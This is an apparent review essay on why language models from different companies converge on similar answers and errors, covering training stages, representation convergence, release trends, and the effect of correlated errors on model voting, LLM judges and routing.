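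Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) is better evidence that the practice is common. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training Chinese models on the output of American ones.

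Some of the stylistic evidence fits these accusations. Desai and colleagues' study found two Chinese models whose texts passed for Claude's. Kimi K3 is made by Moonshot, one of the three companies that Anthropic named, but the maker of GLM-5.3 was not among them. Either more companies have trained on Claude's outputs than Anthropic listed, or a model can pick up Claude's style from other sources, such as public datasets or web pages that contain Claude's text.

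Rare answers should be a better sign of copying than common ones, because two unrelated models can both give a common answer such as "oak". Parikh looked for pairs of models that shared unusual answers, after allowing for how often each model avoids the most common answer and how far it strays from it. None of the 5,460 pairs stood out, but the test was weak because two models share very few rare answers across 96 categories. When Parikh pooled the pairs by family, models from the same family did share particular rare answers more often than expected. Common descent therefore does affect rare answers, and a census with many more questions might reveal which models learned from a rival's models.

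Copying by Chinese companies can't explain why American companies' models agree with one another. That agreement must come from something other than copying, unless American companies also train their models on each other's outputs, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that chatbots wrote.

### Training stage by stage

A few developers publish copies of a model saved after each training stage, which lets researchers see at which stage it comes to resemble other models. Much of this work uses OLMo and Tülu 3, two model families from the Allen Institute. The institute pretrained OLMo itself but built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

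Parikh gave the census to such copies and measured the surprisal of their answers relative to those of the 105 models in the main panel. The answers moved most towards the common ones during SFT. For OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion weights, average surprisal fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after SFT, and only slightly further, to 2.15, by the end of training. SFT also raised the share of its answers that matched the panel's most common answer from 23% to 54%.

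Part of that step is just learning to answer questions, because a base model asked for a tree may produce something that isn't one, which counts as a very unusual answer. To separate preference from the ability to answer the question, Parikh took the panel's most common answers in each category, about six on average, and compared the probabilities that the base models gave them. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the large OLMo model, SFT left that figure at 68% but raised the favourite's share of the probability given to these candidates from 44% to 58%.

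"Serendipity" seems to have come from SFT instead. The large OLMo base model never gave the word in 199 usable answers when asked to pick one, so the true rate was probably below about 1.5%. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word, but some of those involve a made-up tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". If another language model wrote those examples, OLMo may have learned the word that model tends to choose. Parikh presents the link between the examples and OLMo's answers only as a correlation, and two smaller models never gave the word at any stage.

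### Planting a metaphor

Fortier and colleagues tested whether SFT can give a model a new favourite metaphor. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples, plus 30 metaphors that taught it the format "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five topics they planned to test, and none used the comparisons they expected to see. The model still had favourites, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. These must have come from pretraining, since the fine-tuning data didn't contain them.

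They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and asked for metaphors with the same prompt. When the added metaphor used the model's existing most common comparison, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common, the figure was 1% to 12%. The model didn't adopt comparisons to food at all. After training on "Time is a sandwich", it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

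SFT can introduce a shared favourite, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and amplify one. In their own follow-up, the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times, even though those copies made up less than 1% of the training data. A real SFT dataset with millions of examples could easily repeat a stock phrase far more often than that, especially if a single teacher model wrote many of the examples. The experiment does show that a favourite already present in the base model takes much less training to bring out.

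Three base models also favoured particular metaphors without any fine-tuning. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", they produced fairly varied comparisons. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." in front made the comparisons much less varied. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, Llama 3.1 chose a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 chose a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3 76%. One answer from Llama and one from OLMo would therefore match at most 24% of the time, even though each model often repeats itself.

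In the paper's sample answers, the finished OLMo models compare time to a river. The answer also depends on the prompt. The Llama base model gave the river metaphor 82% of the time after seeing three well-known metaphors, but only 27% of the time after three less conventional ones. A base model apparently has several likely answers, and later training helps determine which one users see. Shared fine-tuning data could therefore make models agree, even if all of those answers were already likely in the base model.

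A favourite that is already in a base model may not come from human writing. All three base models date from 2024 or later, when the web contained a lot of chatbot text. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to narrow its answers, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that its pretraining text included more assistant-style text. A base model trained only on text from before 2022 would be a better test of whether these favourites come from human writing.

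### Random numbers

When people ask a model for a random number, no answer is better than another, so the task is useful for studying where a model's favourite answers come from. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models 15 tasks of this kind, such as choosing a digit from 0 to 9. They started the model's reply in 100 ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

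The base models' favourite numbers depended heavily on the opening. One opening led to mostly 7s and another to many 1s. After SFT, the opening hardly mattered, and the model's choices closely resembled the base model's choices after one particular opening. The researchers compare this to a liquid freezing around a seed crystal. Later training mostly concentrated probability on the numbers that this "seed" already made likely.

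The researchers also found that an opening for the OLMo 2 base model could serve as the seed for Tülu 3, which was built on a different base model. This suggests that different companies' base models contain similar sets of habits. It is weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because the researchers chose the seed by searching 100 openings for the one closest to Tülu 3's later behaviour, and with so many candidates, one is likely to come fairly close. They didn't find a way to pick the seed in advance, and for open-ended tasks such as one-word metaphors they couldn't find a seed at all.

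### Why the studies point to different stages

Other researchers find large changes at preference optimization. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3's answers with Tülu 3's at each stage after pretraining. The average distance in meaning between their answers fell by about a third at DPO, from 0.252 to 0.172, and slightly further afterward. Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage at which answers lose variety depends on the training data. Across 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 lost most of its variety at SFT, while the version that answers directly also lost a good deal at DPO.

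| Measure | Study | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal among other models' answers, OLMo 3.1 32B | Parikh | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Surprisal among other models' answers, Tülu 8B | Parikh | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |
| Similarity of one model's own answers, OLMo 3 32B | Fortier and colleagues | – | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Similarity of one model's own answers, Tülu 8B | Fortier and colleagues | – | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
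| Variety left in one model's answers, OLMo 3 7B (reasoning) | Karouzos and colleagues | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Variety left in one model's answers, OLMo 3 7B (direct) | Karouzos and colleagues | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Distance between OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's answers | Qiu and colleagues | – | 0.252 | 0.172 | 0.164 |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Fortier and Karouzos measured how much each model repeats itself, which can rise while two models stay far apart, as Llama's rivers and OLMo's thieves show. Parikh and Qiu measured likeness between models. But Qiu and colleagues use the base models only as a reference, because base models need example answers in the prompt to produce answers, so their results can't show whether the fall at DPO was larger or smaller than the change at SFT.

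The effect of DPO also depended on the length of the answers. Tülu's one-word answers became slightly more unusual, while its longer answers became more repetitive and closer in meaning to OLMo's. Longer answers involve choices about which points to cover and how much to explain, and preference optimization can bring two models together on those without changing which tree each names as its favourite. But Qiu and colleagues found that by the end of training, OLMo and Tülu differed more than before in whether they used headings and stock openings.

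Some of these results are also less certain than they look. Fortier and colleagues say that convergence is already pronounced after SFT, but Tülu's score of 0.706 at that stage is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs of answers with different main ideas. If the two sets of scores are comparable, most of the clear repetition in Tülu appeared during DPO. The fall Qiu reports, from 0.252 to 0.172, comes from one pair of model families from the same institute, which may have become alike because their developers used related preference data.

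Evidence from open models best supports the view that pretraining supplies a set of likely favourites and later training, often SFT, fixes the model on some of them. Whether this holds for frontier models is unknown, because their makers don't release the intermediate copies. DeepSeek is a partial exception, since its V3-0324 and V3.2 models descend from the same base model. In Parikh's census they scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, and their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. Even allowing for V3.2's more varied sampling, later training clearly can move a large model away from the common answers.

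### How training narrows the answers

Developers all fine-tune with some version of the same objective, and it tends to narrow a model's answers. If a dataset contains one answer to "Name a tree", training pushes that answer's probability towards 1 and the probability of every other tree towards 0, even if they are good answers. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the output of models from several families. The paper attributes this to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining.

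They then changed the training objective in two ways. The first change multiplies the usual loss $-\log p$ by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. With $\gamma = 2$, a token at 90% gets a weight of 0.01 and a token at 10% gets 0.81, so training gives more weight to tokens the model rates as improbable. The second change keeps the model from becoming overconfident. Together, they produced more varied output of similar quality. The usual objective is therefore a cause of narrowing, and a company could choose another.

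The data matter too. The two versions of OLMo 3 went through the same kinds of training, but the one that learned from two teachers lost 62% of its variety at SFT. Some of that variety came back when the institute retrained a copy on broader examples. The base model kept 93% of its variety when trained directly with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. Some of the loss was harmless, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of coding problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

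An objective that narrows each model's answers doesn't explain why different models narrow to the same ones. Human taste might. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) puts forward the hypothesis that preference data carry a bias towards typical answers, which DPO passes on to the model. The mathematics shows how a small bias of this kind could bring models together. In theory, preference optimization gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

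$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before this stage, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose several answers are equally good, but judges prefer familiar ones, so that $r(y) = \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$. The new probability is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

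A bias of this kind makes models more alike only where they already lean the same way. Suppose Heron names an oak 50% of the time, a maple 30% and a pine 20%, while Marten names them 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. Their answers match about 36% of the time. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, each probability is raised to the fourth power and rescaled. Heron then names an oak 87% of the time and Marten 58%, and they match 54% of the time, though neither has learned anything from the other. If Marten had instead started with 40% for maple and 35% for oak, the match rate would hardly have changed, and a stronger bias would have pushed it towards zero.

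The census gives this explanation mixed support. With one vote per model, 92% of votes went to answers that at least one surveyed student also gave, so the models do choose from the range of answers people give. But the models and the students often had different favourites, and DPO made OLMo say "serendipity" less often, not more. The students listed whatever came to mind, though, which is a different task from judging a chatbot's answers. The judge is also often another model, as with the pairs that GPT judged for OLMo, so what looks like common human taste may partly be preferences passed on from one company's model.

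### Whether models converge on one picture of the world

The last explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations (the long lists of numbers they turn each input into) grow more alike, even if the models differ in design and training data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the reasoning. Text and images are partial views of the same reality, so a model that learns enough from either should arrive at a similar description of it. If this is right, companies that shared no data would still build increasingly similar models.

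Each model arranges its numbers in its own way, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead of the numbers themselves. A local measure shows whether the same inputs are closest to each other in both models, and a global measure compares the whole pattern of distances. If Heron and Marten both place "cat" next to "dog" and "car" next to "lorry", but only Heron puts the animals far from the vehicles, the two models match on the local measure but not on the global one.

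Huh and colleagues found more agreement among more capable models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that some of this agreement can be an artefact of model size. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. They also have more layers, so researchers who report only the best-matching pair of layers are more likely to find a high score by chance. After correction for both effects, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about nearby inputs remained. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

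Even the local agreement is disputed. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that it collapses on larger sets of inputs and concluded that models share only a coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of that collapse to the measure. The ten nearest neighbours among a million inputs are much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the same test becomes stricter as the set grows. The paper argues that many of the conflicting results come from tests that require different degrees of agreement.

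Researchers also don't agree on what common representation the models would be converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which adds that test results depend on the chosen inputs as well as on the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) more modestly suggests that models converge on a shared statistical model of their data. That could happen because the data describe the same world or because the models learned from much the same web pages.

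The hypothesis would explain some kinds of likeness better than others. Models that represent the world accurately should agree on facts, such as that an oak is a tree, but nothing about the world makes "oak" a better answer than "maple" when a model is asked to name a tree. A shared reality also explains shared right answers more easily than shared wrong ones, which more plausibly come from faulty text, questions that invite a particular mistake, or copied training data. To separate the effect of a shared reality from that of shared web text, researchers would need capable models trained on text with little overlap, and the companies that build such models keep their training text secret.

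## Whether the models are growing more alike

Several of these causes should grow stronger with time, as chatbot text spreads across the web, companies keep training on rivals' outputs, and models become more capable. But four studies that follow models from release to release seem to reach four different conclusions about whether the models are growing more alike.

### Closer together on creative prompts

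The clearest evidence of convergence comes from *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. The prompts were the 100 chatbot requests from the Hivemind study and a creativity test that asks for original uses for ten everyday objects. Patel and colleagues grouped the models by release date into nine successive periods and measured embedding distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between models from different companies in the same period.

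On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the chatbot requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. To check that companies with many models weren't producing the trend, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, and the distance fell every time.

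The fall on the creativity test is large. Wenger and Kenett found that people's answers on a similar test were 0.28 further apart than models' answers, so a fall of 0.1 is about a third of that gap if the scores are comparable. The fall on ordinary requests is about 5%, which a user might never notice.

Some of this could be repetition within models instead of likeness between them. For one prompt, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the average similarity between two answers by the same model, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two models' average answers. The average similarity between the models is then

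$$s_{AB} = \sqrt{s_A s_B}\,\cos\theta.$$

If both models become more repetitive, so that $s_A$ and $s_B$ rise from 0.64 to 0.81 while $\cos\theta$ stays at 0.9, the similarity between them rises from 0.58 to 0.73. Their typical answers still point in the same two directions as before. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per model to each prompt, so they couldn't separate an increase in repetition from a convergence in typical answers. They also didn't control for model size or answer length.

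### Closer in theme, further apart in wording

Qiu and colleagues did collect repeated answers from five families of fairly small open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), using one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Embedding distance between families fell by 10%, which agrees with the result for creative prompts, but many of their other measures moved in the opposite direction.

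| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer uses a list | −40% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22% |
| Overall meaning (embedding) | −10% |
| Shared runs of words (BLEU) | +1% |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Length in characters | +32% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78% |
| Whether it opens with a stock remark | +85% |
| Whether it closes with a stock remark | +169% |

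The distance between models changed on 21 of the 25 measures by more than the choice of prompts could explain, and it grew on 14 of those. Answers from the same model mostly became more alike, with the distance between them changing clearly on 22 measures and shrinking on 17. On the measure of how common a model's words are, the distance between models rose from 0.138 to 0.183, while the distance between answers from the same model fell from 0.097 to 0.080.

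The count of 14 out of 21 gives a stock closing remark, which readers may hardly notice, as much weight as the meaning of the whole answer. The trend is mixed on the features that readers do notice, since the models now agree more about lists but less about length.

The sample is also small. Five models a year make only ten pairs, and each family is in four of them. If all five models ended every answer with an offer of further help and one company then trained its model to stop, the share of mismatched pairs would rise from 0 to 40%. The researchers estimated their uncertainty by resampling prompts, so their trends should hold for other prompts but might not for other models. They also couldn't keep size and architecture constant, because few companies release a comparable open model every year.

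The conflict between the two measures of meaning matters most. Sentence matching, which looks for a counterpart to each point, agreed somewhat better with people's ratings, and that is a reason to take the 10% rise in difference it found seriously. But the growing gap in length between answers could explain some of that rise, since the extra sentences in a longer answer may have no counterpart in a shorter one.

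### Different trends at different companies

Parikh compared 58 models from six families in the one-word census and found that later releases within a family tended to give more common answers. The rank correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, and shuffling the order of releases produced a trend that strong only about 4% of the time.

But companies sell small, fast models as well as flagships, and the mix changes over time. Gemini's sequence, for example, starts with a Pro model and ends with several Flash models. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. Still, 58 models are too few to rule out a modest general trend.

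The families differ a good deal. In the table, a negative correlation means that later models of the same tier gave more common answers.

| Family | Correlation within a tier | Surprisal of an earlier model | Surprisal of a later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.47 | 2.06 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini Flash | −0.89 | 1.63 (2.5 Flash) | 1.20 (3.8 Flash) |
| Grok | −0.60 | 1.82 (Grok 4.20) | 1.20 (Grok 4.7) |
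| Qwen flagships | −0.70 | 1.98 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 1.20 (Qwen 3.8) |
| Claude flagships | +0.40 | 1.00 (Opus 4.5) | 1.67 (Opus 5) |
| DeepSeek | no steady trend | 1.61 (V3-0324) | 1.81 (V4 Pro) |

Claude's answers became more common up to Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the census, and then several fifth-generation models moved away from the consensus. Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, but Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were back at 1.30 and 1.35. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers would be −0.40, but Parikh excluded Claude after seeing the results, so this is only suggestive. Scores in other families can also jump from one release to the next. GPT-5.5 scored 1.28, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.94 and GPT-6 Sol 1.37.

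The census could show a false trend because it compares every model with a pool of mostly recent ones. An old model might look unusual only because the favourites have changed. However, the ranking hardly changed when Parikh scored the models against pools balanced across three release eras. Reasoning could also distort the trend, since it tends to make a model's answers more conventional. Many recent models reason by default, while GPT-3.5 had no reasoning mode, so part of the decline at some companies may come from a setting that users can change.

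In categories where one word made up at least 80% of answers, newer models chose that word more often. The newest model in each family averaged 0.48 bits and the oldest 1.04, so the newest models' answers were about one and a half times as common among the other models as the oldest models' answers.

### A widening range of facts

Wright and colleagues, who studied models dating from late 2022 to August 2025, found the most optimistic trend. The effective number of claims per topic generally rose from version to version in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, though not in Qwen. GPT-5's number was more than five times GPT-4o's.

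They then applied the embedding measure from the Hivemind study to the same answers, and most of the trend disappeared. Only Gemma 1 and GPT-5 showed much change. The encoder they used gave a similarity of 0.94 to a sentence saying that Claude Shannon was the father of information theory and one saying that he was not, so the measure will easily miss a change in the range of claims.

This widening is not direct evidence of whether the models are growing more alike. Suppose that in 2023 Heron gives ten facts about the Berlin Wall and Marten gives ten different ones, and that by 2026 both give the same hundred. Each model's range has grown tenfold, and their overlap has gone from none to complete. Finding out whether anything like this has happened would require comparing different models' claims on the same topic. The study's 70 million claims could probably support that comparison.

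### Which disagreements are real

| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Parikh | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 68, about half of them open | 15 fairly small open models | 58, mostly closed | 27, all open except three |
| Prompts | Creative tasks and chatbot requests | Chatbot requests | Categories to answer in one word | Requests for information |
| Answers per model to each prompt | 1 | At least 30 | 8 | 1 |
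| Compared with | Other companies' models from the same period | Other families from the same year, and the model itself | All the other models in the census | The model's own answers on the topic |
| Control for size | None | Closest available sizes | Two tiers | Three size classes |
| Trend | Closer in broad meaning | Closer in broad meaning, further apart in most details | Differs by company | Each model covers more claims |

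The first two studies both find that embedding distance has fallen, but their interpretations differ on whether newer models make the same points or only share a theme.

Rising repetition is also compatible with a wider range of facts. Qiu's group gave a model the same prompt many times, while Wright's group pooled a model's answers to 200 kinds of request. A newer model could write nearly the same essay every time and still include more facts in it.

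The embedding study and the census may really conflict. Both cover the big companies' products, but the embedding study finds a general trend, while the census finds one only at some companies. However, the census also showed a general decline before it controlled for tier, and the embedding study has no such control. Splitting the embedding study's 68 models into small ones and flagships would be an easy way to check whether the disagreement remains. The difference in tasks could still explain a disagreement, since models might agree more on slogans without agreeing more on trees.

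### Shared errors in more accurate models

Evidence that errors are converging is less direct. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Newer models are usually more accurate, which suggests that errors are growing more alike over time, but neither study sorted models by release date to measure this. Goel et al. also found the pattern stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and they doubt that changing the architecture alone would restore much variety.

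A higher rate of agreement on errors may not mean that models are growing more alike, because better models have fewer errors left, and those are on harder questions. Suppose two models, Heron and Marten, take an exam with four options per question. On 10 trick questions, both always choose the same tempting wrong answer. On the other 90, they err independently and at random. If each misses 40% of the ordinary questions, both miss about 14.4 of them and give the same wrong answer on 4.8. Including the trick questions, they agree on 14.8 of the 24.4 questions they both miss, or 61%. If they improve until each misses only 10% of the ordinary questions, they agree on 10.3 of 10.9, or 94%. The models look far more alike, but they behave exactly as before on the trick questions and share fewer wrong answers in total.

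A rising correlation can also go with less shared failure. Gorbett and colleagues study false agreement, which means that two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 40% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They then accept the same false claim 23.2% of the time. If their error rates fall to 10% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, that figure drops to 6.4%, so people who rely on the pair are much safer overall. But when one model errs, the other now makes the same mistake 64% of the time instead of 58%, so it is slightly worse at catching the first one's errors.

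*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) offers a possible counterexample to the claim that better models err more alike. It scored how far models deviated on each of 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed either figure. A single pair on 62 tasks can't overturn results from hundreds of models, but it suggests that highly accurate models need not make similar errors.

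### What would settle the matter

To show convincingly whether the models are growing more alike, researchers would need to give the same prompts to every important model when it comes out, for several years. Parikh argues for such a fixed public test and for keeping the transcripts, because old models can't be tested once companies withdraw them. Retrospective studies done in 2026 can include only the models that are still available, which may not be typical of their time.

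The comparison should use the same companies throughout, with one flagship and one small model from each, and with reasoning both on and off where possible. It should collect enough answers per prompt to measure how often each model repeats its own answers. Dividing the match rate between two models by the geometric mean of their repetition rates would keep an increase in repetition from being mistaken for an increase in similarity. For one-word answers, this ratio is 1 if two models give the same answers at the same rates and 0 if they never give the same answer.

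Measuring similarity between longer answers requires counting the ideas or claims that two models share, as well as computing an embedding score. If only the embedding score rose over time, the models would be converging on themes. If the number of shared ideas or claims rose too, people who consult several assistants would be getting less from each extra one.

Tieman and Markou's design is a good way to compare errors. They ran each model five times on every question, which gives up to 25 pairings per question for any two models, and left out the pairings in which both were right. They measured separately how often both models fail when at least one does, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Repeating this on a fixed set of questions, and reporting the ones that old and new models both miss, would remove the false impression given by the trick questions above. The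 number of shared failures should appear next to any correlation, since one can rise while the other falls.

Publishing the prompts creates a problem because companies can train on them. Parikh predicts that models released after the census will give more varied answers to it, or say "serendipity" less often, than the earlier trend implies. A second, secret set of prompts would show whether such a change extended beyond the published ones. Short-term instability seems a smaller problem. When Parikh asked 41 models 31 of the census questions again about three months later, the answers had changed barely more than two random halves of the same data differ from each other.

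## What shared errors do to voting, judging and cross-checking

People who don't trust a single model often consult several. They take a majority vote, have one model grade another's work, or accept an answer once two models agree on it. How much they gain depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

### Why a majority can beat its members

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose three assistants, Heron, Marten and Plover, each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and err independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

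$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

With nine such assistants the majority would be right 98% of the time, and with enough of them it would almost never be wrong. (If each assistant were right less than half the time, adding more would make the majority worse.)

Now suppose that every assistant gets the same 10% of questions wrong. On the rest, each errs independently one time in nine, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is now right 86.9% of the time and a majority of nine 89.9%. No number of assistants can raise accuracy above 90%, because extra votes only cancel errors that the voters don't share.

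Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a "fundamental tension" between the two things Condorcet's argument needs, competent voters and independent ones. The trap questions are an example. The assistants are competent over all the questions combined, but their errors aren't independent. The dependence disappears when the trap questions and ordinary questions are treated separately, but then the assistants are no longer competent on the trap questions.

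### The effective number of votes

A common way to express the loss is to ask how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. Record each judge's result as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Let each result have variance $\sigma^2$ and let every pair of judges have error correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ results then has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right].$$

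The average of $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Survey statisticians use the same formula, because ten people from one street reveal less about a city than ten people from different streets. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The task was natural language inference, which means reading two sentences and deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people each had labelled, and counted the most common human label as correct. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so

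$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

Even an unlimited supply of judges this correlated would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When Kohli simulated judges with the same error patterns who voted independently, their majority was right about 94% of the time. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

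On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel's majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points. That comparison slightly favors the best judge, since identifying it requires a set of correct answers.

People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so a judge that "erred" may have sided with a large minority. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so human disagreement doesn't explain the result. The simulated 94% is less certain, because the simulation accounts for difficulty only through human disagreement, and some pairs may be especially hard for models.

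Larger panels add little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used sentence pairs from the same collection and found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, though. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel beat each of its members.

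### High correlation with high accuracy

The effective number measures how precisely a panel's average is known, and it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give this warning in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and their results illustrate it. They had several panels choose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
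|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All of the above | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three companies, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Although they had the fewest effective votes, their majority vote was the most accurate because they rarely erred. On 300 cases from a second dataset, about safety, their majority was right 68.0% of the time, less often than their average member, while the mixed panel reached 71.3%.

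Correlation matters more directly when researchers use a panel to decide which of two AI systems is better. Ten judges who each vote on 100 cases cast 1,000 votes, but treating those votes as independent evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues simulated many such comparisons. In up to 28% of them, one system's lead was statistically significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each case once.

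### The co-failure ceiling

Models can also be combined without voting. A router picks which model answers each question, and a cascade tries a cheap model first and switches to a stronger one if the first model's confidence seems low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that voting, routing and cascades all have the same limit. Let the co-failure rate $\beta$ be the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong. Any method that picks one of the models' answers will be wrong on those questions, so its accuracy is at most $1-\beta$. The limit doesn't cover methods that use the models' answers to write a new one.

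Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, so $\beta$ was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model solved 83.6%, so perfectly choosing among the models' answers to each problem could have added 11.2 points.

Achieving that gain is much harder. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four routers, and the best achieved about 9% of the possible improvement. One router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

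The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 cases, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. The best model's score also looks low for a 2026 model on problems written for school students, so the automatic grading may have rejected some correct answers. Chen had already regraded everything once, after finding that the original grader penalised wordy models.

Researchers usually report the average correlation between pairs of models, and this understates how often the whole pool fails. From the pairwise correlations, Chen's standard statistical models predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1% to 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. A small example shows why pairs can't settle the matter. Suppose Heron, Marten and Plover each miss 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and each pair of them shares 8 misses. The shared misses could fall in either of these ways:

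| | Same 8 questions for every pair | Different 8 questions for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three | 8 | 0 |
| Missed by exactly two | 0 | 24 |
| Missed by exactly one | 36 | 12 |
| Missed by none | 56 | 64 |
| Co-failure ceiling | 92% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 92% | 76% |

In both columns, every pair of assistants has an error correlation of 0.25 and the panel has two effective votes. But in the second column the majority does worse than any single assistant, even though a router that always picked the best assistant for each question would never be wrong.

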